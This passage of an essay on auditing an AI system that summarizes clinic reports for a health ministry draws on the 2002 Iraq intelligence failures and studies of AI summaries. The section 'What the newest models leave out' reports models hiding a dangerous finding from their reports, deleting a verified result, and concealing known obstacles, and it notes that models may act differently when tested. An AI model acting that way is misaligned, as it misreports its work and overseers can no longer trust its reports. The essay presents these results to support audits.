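The ministry should also not let the synthesizer's operators decide alone what information it collects. If they stop asking for the clinics' reports because the reports look repetitive, they will be making that decision alone, as Zeira did with the listening devices. The ministry also should not close its district laboratories or run down its drug stocks in the expectation that the synthesizer will give warning. Israel's army made that mistake when it planned around a promise of several days' notice.

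Finally, someone has to write down the system's assumptions and what would show them to be wrong, a safeguard that Shlaim recommended after 1973. Some of those assumptions will be in the system prompt. The cautious-looking instruction "Leave out unconfirmed reports" would make the synthesizer discard the first sign of anything new, since nobody has confirmed it yet. A written exception could require it to pass on any report of treatment failure, confirmed or not.

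If the ministry cannot arrange all this for outbreaks, it should not make the AI system their only assessor. The system can still be lead assessor and write the daily brief, as long as the drug-resistance team has its own access to the reports and its own budget for tests.

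## How a central summary hides its errors: the Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told the president and Congress, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

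Unlike Israel in 1973, Washington had several offices authorized to interpret the evidence, and some objected in writing. Many of the important doubts were recorded before the war, but they became less visible as analysts turned raw reports into papers, papers into the estimate, and the estimate into public statements.

The fullest account of how that happened is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Committee staff read more than 20,000 pages to see whether the reporting supported each judgment. They found that most of the major judgments were either overstated or unsupported, though the reporting did support the judgment on missiles. A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb examined the same failure in its *Case Study* (2005).

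Senators asked for the estimate in September, during the debate on authorizing war, and the agencies produced it in under three weeks. Its managers would ideally have taken about three months. They assembled it largely from existing papers and did not send it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces such estimates, told the Senate committee that outsiders would have changed little: "all you could have called in is an amen chorus."

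### From one engineer to the Security Council

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Starting in 2000, he told German intelligence officers that he had worked on seven mobile plants for making biological weapons. He spoke in English and Arabic, and interpreters put his words into German. According to the Senate committee, officers of the US Defense Department's human intelligence service did little more than translate the German reports into English and pass them along.

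The analysts who relied on Curveball never met him. Only one American intelligence official did before the war, a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. When they met in May 2000, the specialist found Curveball badly hung over and worried that he might be an alcoholic. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote that inconsistencies in Curveball's reports compromised their value. The officer responsible for collecting the reports could not tell the committee whether anyone had followed up on the inconsistencies.

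The agencies' early papers kept part of this doubt. Later ones kept less, as the wording shows.

| Document | What its authors wrote about biological weapons | Doubt left for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency assessment, December 2000 | The agencies "cannot confirm" production; one source reports seven mobile plants | Single source, information unconfirmed |
| Estimate, main text, October 2002 | Iraq has mobile plants, according to "multiple" sources | None about Curveball's reliability |
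| Estimate, summary | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons"; "we judge" that the biological programme has grown | Only the words "we judge", and not in the first sentence |
| Public paper, 4 October 2002 | The same claims without "we judge" | None |
| Colin Powell's speech to the UN, February 2003 | An eyewitness and three other sources describe the mobile programme | None |

The biggest change was in the estimate, which replaced "could have" with "has". A CIA biological weapons analyst later told the committee that the sentence should have begun with "we assess". A State Department analyst said that without Curveball they could honestly have written only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts for one.

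The CIA had one more chance to restore the caveat on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Powell spoke to the Security Council. The specialist who had met Curveball emailed the deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force to warn that the handlers were still trying to establish whether Curveball was who he said he was. The deputy chief replied that war was coming regardless, and that the "Powers That Be probably aren't terribly interested" in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

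The two men met that evening, but the deputy chief did not take the matter further. He told the committee that the CIA's analysts had heard these objections many times, and he assumed they had resolved them. Powell never heard the objections. George Tenet, the CIA director, said that someone should have raised them.

Two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability were removed from their positions by their managers for "causing waves". Cirincione (2005), a critic of the Silberman-Robb Commission's conclusions, points to this account deep in the commission's report.

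### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. Each was 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them because they might have a nuclear use. A strong enough tube can serve as the rotor of a gas centrifuge, the part that spins uranium in gas form at very high speed to enrich it.

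On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. The next day the Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, wrote that another use was more likely. Within a month it had identified that use as an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, which Iraq already made from similar tubes. In August its analysts reported that the two sets of tubes had the same alloy and dimensions.

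The CIA had meanwhile written that the tubes' dimensions matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s, but the tubes were more than twice as long as the ones in that design, and their walls were more than three times as thick. By July 2002 the agency had produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, none with further evidence that they were for centrifuges. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read them and object. Tenet told the Senate committee that he did not learn of the dispute until September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

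The CIA also drew confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The centre was the government's authority on such weapons, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, according to the Silberman-Robb Commission. The centre's Iraq analyst had not read the Energy Department's papers and knew the department's position only from the CIA and the DIA, which both rejected it.

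One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002 on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges, which was the point in dispute. In the estimate, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission criticises the agencies most harshly over the tubes because the question was technical and the important facts were available.

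### Judgments built on judgments

The Senate committee uses "layering" to mean building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. It accepts that analysts often have to work this way. Layering becomes misleading when the new assessment leaves out the doubts attached to the earlier ones.

The estimate's claims about chemical weapons are the clearest example, because readers could not have known how much those claims depended on sightings of one type of tanker truck. Analysts had decided that the truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was the main basis for their claims that Iraq had resumed production and might hold as much as 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, much of it added in the last year.

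Suppose each of those three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right if the one before it was right. All three would then be right only 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The analyst who took the last step could honestly report 70 percent confidence in it, and readers would have no reason to think the chance of all three being right was about half that.

Caveats can also disappear when nobody makes a bad inference. Suppose a caveat has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round of summary and a report goes through three rounds. The chance that the caveat reaches the reader is:

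0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 73 percent of the caveats survive. If the health ministry's morning brief has 40 claims with one important caveat each, the minister will miss about 11 caveats on an average day. Each round would still look respectable if someone checked it only against the round before, so an auditor needs to compare the final brief with the raw reports. The ministry also has to measure its own system's survival rate, since 90 percent is only an assumption.

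An AI synthesizer can also layer new conclusions on old ones without anyone planning it. If the ministry files each morning's brief in the same store as the clinics' reports, the system may retrieve its own earlier conclusions and treat them as evidence. The simplest precaution is to keep finished briefs in a separate store and have the system write each new one from raw reports. This takes more computing and loses some useful context, so staff may want to let the system use old briefs for background but not cite them in support of a claim.

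### One source that looks like several

The Senate committee received 112 reports from Curveball's interviews. All of them depended on whether one man was telling the truth, so they can look like more evidence than they were.

The agencies had other sources on mobile laboratories, but they added little. One asylum seeker had supplied a single report on the subject. The specialist who had met Curveball wrote of it, "we sure didn't give much credence to this report when it came out." Another source, a defector whom an Iraqi exile group had brought to the DIA, described mobile laboratories for research and did not mention production plants.

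Analysts also took satellite photographs as confirmation because they showed buildings where Curveball had said they were. But the photographs showed no mobile plants, and someone who had worked in Iraq could have known about the buildings without seeing a biological weapon.

The defector's case shows how a withdrawn report can stay in use. His DIA debriefer thought he had embellished his story and been coached, but the DIA's March 2002 report left this out and called him reliable. In May the DIA issued a notice that his information was unreliable and partly invented, yet the intelligence agencies still cited him in the October estimate. Powell also used him in his speech. A defence officer who knew of the notice attended two meetings on the speech, but the draft did not identify the source and the officer did not realise it was the defector.

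The Silberman-Robb Commission thought that a uniform rule for recalling or reissuing such reports could have prevented this. Software makes a rule like that easy to follow. If the ministry's system records which reports support which claims, it can automatically flag every brief that used a withdrawn report.

Powell had tried to protect himself. According to a State Department officer who worked on the speech, he wanted every item corroborated and would not use anything from a single source. The claim about the mobile plants passed that test because it appeared to have four sources.

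The format of the President's Daily Brief made repetition more misleading. The White House refused to let the Senate committee read the relevant briefs, but the commission saw some of them. It found that they shared many of the estimate's faults and had others that came from the format. The items were too short for many caveats, and the headlines had none. A steady run of items on one subject also gave the impression that evidence was building up, even when every item came from the same source. In the overview to its full report, the commission called the daily reports "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate.

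The estimate at least had to go through other agencies, which could insist on including a dissent. But CIA analysts wrote the daily briefs and CIA officers presented them, and the Senate committee noted that the officers might or might not mention another agency's disagreement.

A minister who reads an AI brief every morning could be misled in the same way. To prevent this, the brief could mark each recurring item as "new evidence" or "no new evidence since Tuesday", and give the number of original sources instead of reports. The same four patients might appear in the nurse's own report, the district's weekly return and a regional bulletin.

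### Where the dissent went

The estimate did record disagreement. Its summary included, in parentheses, the Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably not part of the nuclear programme. A text box gave the view of the State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme at all. Both departments' detailed technical objections were in an annex. The Air Force argued in a footnote that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading biological agents.

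The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary. Those who read only the summary learned that the Energy Department disagreed, but not why.

The phrase "most agencies" made the dissent look weaker than it was. The majority on the aluminum tubes consisted of the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency. The last two collect intelligence but do not produce all-source analysis. The Senate committee found that the agencies that do were split two against two, with the government's nuclear experts among the dissenters. An AI synthesizer that writes "most reports suggest" makes the same mistake if it gives every report equal weight, regardless of how much each author knows about the subject.

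Three days after the estimate, the CIA director published an unclassified version. Its editors had removed "we judge" and "we assess" from several sentences, which presented opinions as facts. The official in charge told the committee that he had done this for style. He did not know whose name the paper would carry, so he had asked the drafter to avoid "we". He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was an assessment.

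In the estimate, the agencies admitted to having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The public paper omitted this admission but kept a figure of a few hundred tonnes. It also left out the Air Force's objection and referred to the Energy Department's experts only as "some" specialists. Officials explained that they did not name dissenting agencies in public because doing so might help Iraq choose a believable cover story. The public paper also added that Iraq might use biological agents against the American homeland, a claim absent from the corresponding judgment in the estimate.

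The change of style shows why anyone writing a system prompt should be careful with style rules. "Avoid the first person" and "keep each item under 30 words" both look harmless, but either could remove caveats from every item in a brief. Before adopting such a rule, the ministry should run the same reports with and without it and compare which caveats remain.

Britain had a similar problem. The Butler Review, an official inquiry of 2004, examined the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's central assessments, had warned ministers about the limits of its information, but the dossier left those warnings out. Butler thought readers might have believed the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. He also criticized the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, because the dossier did not explain what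 kind of weapons the underlying intelligence report was thought to be about.

The British assessors, though, were more careful about the tubes than most of the American agencies. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, the British wrote that the tubes might suit a centrifuge after some modification, but that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

### Groupthink or a reasonable mistake

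The Senate committee concluded that the agencies suffered from groupthink. They shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes and read ambiguous evidence as support for it. The committee found the same problem in how they gathered evidence. Collectors were told to find out the extent and location of the weapons, whose existence was taken for granted. Officers tended to assume that Iraqis who denied the programmes were lying or did not know. The agencies also did not use standard methods for testing a shared belief, such as a red team (a group assigned to attack the prevailing view).

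Analysts also found explanations for contrary evidence. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate. Many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. When Iraq claimed that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called it a cover story. The Silberman-Robb Commission observed that the analysts' theory had become almost impossible to disprove. If either finding weapons or finding none would support the theory, the searches could not test it.

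The agencies' defenders reply that the conclusion was reasonable on the evidence at the time. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, and had obstructed inspectors for years. Other countries' intelligence services also believed he had such weapons. Only a few of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give them up. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion.

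The commission accepted part of this defence and did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq still had weapons. It did blame them for coming to presume it, and for not telling leaders how little evidence they had. This judgement seems right, and the State Department's dissent supports it. The department's analysts agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but they looked at the same evidence and found no compelling case that he was rebuilding the programme.

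Jervis also objected to the word "groupthink", which the psychologist Irving Janis had used for small, close-knit groups whose members value agreement. The word fits the tubes dispute poorly, since two sets of experts argued over the tubes for well over a year. It fits the biological weapons judgment better, because no agency seriously dissented from it. A red team might have helped there by arguing the other side. The tubes dispute already had a well-informed opposition, and the agencies needed a way to get its reasons to the people making the decision.

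Whether political pressure contributed is still disputed. Both American inquiries reported no evidence that it had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said the sudden shift from earlier assessments suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

### The standards adopted afterwards

The law that created the Director of National Intelligence in 2004 also required someone to check finished intelligence for quality. The director's office issued two sets of rules in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

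Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for analysis. Analysts must describe how credible their sources are, explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, distinguish information from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They must also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, which would have drawn attention to the change from "could have" to "has".

The directive assigns fixed percentage ranges to words of probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, the strength of the evidence behind a judgment. They might think an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one untested source.

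Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in endnotes and describe anything that affects a source's quality. It also encourages a short statement about the evidence as a whole, including which sources matter most to the main judgments. From an honest statement of that kind in 2002, readers would have learned that the claim about mobile plants rested mainly on one man whom the analysts had never met.

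Endnotes are a weaker defence against layering. A note that cites an earlier assessment leaves the reader at least one step from the raw report, and a busy leader is unlikely to follow it. It would also help to require an AI synthesizer to trace every citation back to a raw report and show that report's caveats beside the claim.

The public knows little about how well the agencies comply. The director's office reviews finished products against the standards and reports to Congress, but does not routinely publish the results. One experiment suggests that compliance is also hard to measure. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 trained raters score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria from Directive 203. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, but the combined scores of several raters were much more consistent. The researchers recommended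 at least three raters per report and expected real intelligence products to be harder to judge.

A ministry that wants to audit its synthesizer against these standards should therefore budget for three reviewers. If each needs two hours to compare a brief with its raw reports, checking one brief a week takes six hours of staff time. A single reviewer would need only two hours, but the ministry could not tell whether a poor score was due to the brief or the reviewer.

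## Testing an AI synthesizer for omissions, lost caveats and false confidence

Senate staff found the faults in the Iraq estimate by comparing it with the raw reporting, but only after the war. An institution can compare an AI synthesizer's output with the source material before relying on the synthesizer, and keep doing so afterwards.

How to test an AI synthesizer well is still partly an open question. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a language model's summaries meet Directive 203, the American standards for analysis. It notes that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so one good result proves little. Part of the answer comes from studies of AI summaries, and much of the rest comes from ordinary sampling statistics.

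### Five faults and how visible they are

A synthesizer can get the nurse's report from the border clinic wrong in at least five ways.

| Fault | What the minister reads | What the reports contain | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "Two malaria patients have died" | No report of any death | Open the cited source |
| Misattributed source | "The national laboratory suspects a bad batch" | Only the nurse suspects it | Open the cited source |
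| Claim broader than the evidence | "Malaria treatment is failing at the border" | Four patients at one clinic have not improved | Compare the wording with the source |
| Dropped caveat or dissent | "A border clinic suspects a bad batch" | The nurse also cannot rule out resistance | Read the whole report, and others on the subject |
| Document never retrieved | Nothing | The nurse's entire report | Search the store independently |

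The first three leave a sentence that a reader can compare with its source. A dropped caveat is harder to notice because the remaining sentence is true and the linked passage supports it. If the caveat came from another office's report, the link doesn't lead to that report. If the system never retrieves a document, the reader has no sentence about it to check.

Searchers are poor judges of what they have missed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers searching about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least three-quarters of the relevant documents and believed they had them, but had found about a fifth. Most of what they retrieved was relevant, which is probably why the search looked successful.

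### What the newest models leave out

In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (November 2026) tested whether models would report a discovery that could do harm. They told each model that it was a research agent that had made and verified a major finding and had to report its progress to an organization. They also mentioned that such reports often leak to the military. Two or three ordinary findings accompanied the main one. In one case the main finding was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompt did not describe any finding as dangerous.

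OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports and also deleted the result in 57 percent of the trials. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted a finding, and when they did, their reports always disclosed it.

The reader of a GPT-5.6 report in this scenario would have seen a list of ordinary findings and had no reason to suspect that one was missing. The scenario is artificial, and a health ministry will rarely ask its synthesizer to report a way to break encryption. But it might ask for a summary of a laboratory's work on a dangerous pathogen, and a line in the system prompt about who receives the brief could change what the model leaves out. The ministry can test such a line the way it would test a style rule.

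A second result from that month concerns more routine omissions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, as relayed by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the models had not simply failed to notice the problems.

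OpenAI ran these tests on tasks, not on intelligence summaries, but a synthesizer also runs into obstacles. Suppose 80 of the ministry's 1,200 reports fail to load one night because a district's connection is down. If the brief doesn't mention the missing reports, the minister may take the lack of news from that district as a good sign.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The ministry could write similar instructions, but it would be more reliable to have ordinary software, rather than the model, count how many reports arrived, opened and failed, and print those numbers at the top of the brief.

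### Claims broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that instructions can also backfire. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and counted three kinds of change that broadened a conclusion: dropping a number or a limit on who was studied, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

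One trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a claim that the drug was an effective and safe treatment option for this group. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of AI summaries of those abstracts that contained a broad conclusion, first after a plain request and then after a request with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

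| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They have not tested this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at 0 than at 0.7.

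The study also has one of the better comparisons with people. Peters and Chin-Yee collected expert summaries of 100 full-length medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. This was a demanding comparison, since a tired official or a press office might do worse than the experts.

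The percentages probably overstate the practical harm. A summary counted as broader if it changed "coffee did not increase" extra heartbeats to "does not increase" them, a change that would mislead few doctors. The differences between models and prompts are more useful than the absolute rates, and they give the ministry a reason to test any sentence about accuracy before adding it to the system prompt.

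### Sources that don't support the claim

The largest study of wrong attribution is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC and other members. Journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries graded answers about the news that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists asked each assistant to rely on their own organization's material where possible.

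The journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent. The most common problem was sourcing. In 31 percent of answers, sources were missing, wrong or did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 percent, and missing context in 14 percent. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three.

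When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France programme and presented the joke as fact. It also added words to a quotation from the programme and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A reader who saw a public broadcaster's name and a working link would have had good reason to feel reassured.

The rate of faults varied widely with the type of question. Excluding problems with sources, the journalists found significant faults in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. Death tolls change by the hour and early reports disagree, as they do in an outbreak. A ministry that tests its synthesizer on hospital addresses will therefore learn little about how accurately it reports on an epidemic.

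The journalists did not grade human answers, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. They were also judging the use of their own organizations' work, which gave them both the knowledge to check the answers and a stake in the result.

### Long files and conflicting reports

A synthesizer has to find what matters in hundreds of reports that partly disagree, a much larger input than a half-page scientific abstract. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) built collections of about 100 documents and placed each known fact in several of them. They asked models to summarize the facts on a topic and cite every document that contained each one. Their score combined how many facts the summary covered with how accurate its citations were.

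People scored an estimated 56 percent, which suggests that the task is hard for anyone. Even when Laban and colleagues told the AI systems which documents were relevant, the systems scored at least ten points lower than people. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20 percent when they had to read the whole collection.

Summaries also left out differences between sources. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles that gave differing information. On average, GPT-4's summaries included less than 40 percent of the differing information. An official who read one would have thought the sources agreed more than they did.

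The position of information in the input also affects how well models use it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 or more documents and varied its position. Models did best when the answer was near the beginning or the end. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 Turbo did less well with the answer in the middle than with no documents.

These models are all old, and current ones can take in much longer files, so the percentages are a poor guide to the results a ministry would get today. The experimental designs are still worth copying. Repeated summarizing is still a known problem. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that each round of condensing a long session can leave out details, such as why a fix had failed, and it gave the model a way to keep notes instead.

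### Whether newer models do better

Newer models do better on some of these tests and worse on others. The EBU reports that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between two rounds of testing. Over a similar period, Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to make broader claims than older ones. One explanation they offer is that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones. GPT-6 Astra was far more open about a deleted finding than GPT-5.6, but its successor, GPT-6.2, was worse than Astra at mentioning obstacles.

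So a supplier's upgrade can reduce one fault and worsen another, and the ministry can't tell which from a general benchmark score. The ministry should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Its contract should require notice of the change and let the ministry keep using the old version until the tests are done.

### An audit for the ministry

Before launch, the ministry can run the synthesizer for a month while its staff keep writing the morning brief by hand. The minister reads only the human brief, and auditors check both briefs. This delays the launch by a month, but it lets the ministry measure its own staff's error rate on its own reports, which it can't get from any of the studies.

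The simplest check is to trace claims back to their sources. An auditor draws 300 of the month's 1,200 claims at random, spread over many days so that errors from a single day don't dominate the sample. Reviewers compare each claim with the raw reports behind it and record whether it is invented, cites the wrong source, is worded more broadly than the reports or leaves out a caveat.

A fault rate that looks small for a single claim adds up over a whole brief. If 1 percent of claims are faulty and faults are independent, the chance that a 40-claim brief contains at least one is:

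1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

That comes to about 120 mornings a year. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same system as 99 percent accurate.

Suppose the reviewers find no fault in the 300 claims. If the true rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 would contain no faults only about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The ministry can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean claims. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, the ministry would need about 3,000 clean claims.

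If the reviewers find three faults instead, the best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Next month's sample could easily contain one fault or five even if the system hasn't changed. Managers should know this before they praise or blame anyone for a change in the count.

Tracing begins with the brief, so it can miss a dissent in a report that the brief never cites. To test for such omissions, auditors can write 60 realistic reports that each contain a known doubt or disagreement, add them to real reports in a copy of the system, and check which doubts and disagreements reach the brief. Using a copy keeps the invented reports away from the minister. The copy must have the same model, system prompt and retrieval settings as the live system, or the results will apply to a system the ministry doesn't use.

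A brief can't include every objection in 1,200 reports, so each planted dissent should challenge a claim that the brief would make anyway. If the brief would list 200 spare beds in a district, for instance, the planted report might come from a hospital director who says that half of them have no nurses. Auditors should agree in advance on what counts as preserving the dissent, because a brief could note that "some sources differ" without mentioning the lack of nurses.

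The 60 reports also need to differ from one another, because 60 versions of the same objection would mostly repeat one test. Some doubts should appear in the first sentence and some in the last, and some should come from junior staff. The reports should also look ordinary, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

If all 60 dissents survive, the loss rate is probably below 5 percent, by the same rule of three. But if each of 40 daily claims has one important caveat, a loss rate just under 5 percent would still mean the minister misses nearly two caveats a day.

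The last check is for reports that the system missed entirely. An epidemiologist can read a random sample of 100 reports that aren't reflected in the brief, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. If two of the 100 belonged in the brief, the estimate is 20 missed reports a day out of 1,000, though with such a small sample the true number could be as low as 2 or as high as 70. Lawyers use a similar check on documents that their software has set aside.

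For a subject where a missed report would be very costly, the ministry needs a more focused search. Suppose the drug-resistance team looks through a month of reports for treatment failures, using its own methods and without seeing the system's list. It finds 40. The system has retrieved 50, and 32 reports are on both lists. The system therefore found 32 of the team's 40, or 80 percent. If it finds the same share of all such reports, the total is about:

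50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5

The two lists together contain 58 different reports, and the store probably holds four or five more that neither the team nor the system found. This estimate depends on the team and the system missing different things. If neither can read handwritten scans, both will miss them and the system will look better than it is. The team can guard against that by phoning a few clinics to ask what they sent, then looking for those reports in the store.

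False confidence needs a separate check because a forecast can match its source and still overstate how likely an event is. Auditors can collect every forecast that the brief called "likely" and later count how many came true. The ranges in Directive 203 imply that 55 to 80 of every 100 should come true. If only 40 do, the ministry should make the synthesizer use weaker words or find out which kinds of forecast are often wrong.

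At three minutes a claim, tracing 300 claims takes each reviewer 15 hours, or 45 hours for the three reviewers that a reliable score requires. Planting 60 dissents might take another 40 hours, if each one takes 40 minutes to write and score. With the reading sample and a day for the focused search, a full audit takes just under 100 hours of staff time. Reading all the reports by hand takes 40 hours a day, so the audit uses about two and a half days of the time the system saves. A second AI model could reduce the staff time by doing some of the tracing, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

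### Why readers catch few errors

Many of the brief's readers will not be looking for mistakes, so relying on them to notice errors is a poor substitute for testing, though it would cost less. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately, as do almost half of those under 35.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments, many of them with pilots. People followed wrong advice from machines and failed to act when a machine did not alert them. The second mistake is the more likely one when a brief omits something. Experts made both mistakes, and training or instructions did not prevent them.

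*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on their diagnoses, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice.

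Experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. A veteran epidemiologist will probably catch more of a synthesizer's mistakes than a new minister, but people in both studies could see the wrong advice, and readers have less evidence to help them detect an omission.

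Rare errors are easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If 1 percent of a synthesizer's claims are faulty, an aide who checks four each morning would encounter a fault about once every 25 days, and it is natural to check less carefully after three weeks without encountering one.

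Auditors can miss faults too, which makes a clean sample of 300 claims weaker evidence than it appears. The ministry can measure how many they miss by mixing 30 claims with known faults into the sample. If the auditors together catch only 21, or 70 percent, a clean result on the real claims shows a fault rate below about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. The known faults should also help keep auditors alert, which is one reason airport security staff are occasionally shown fake images of weapons on their screens.

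### Display choices that help

Some ways of presenting AI output lead people to check it more, and others less. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. When the model provided sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. A synthesizer's "why we think so" paragraph may therefore make a bad claim more persuasive, and the space would be better used for the passage from the raw report.

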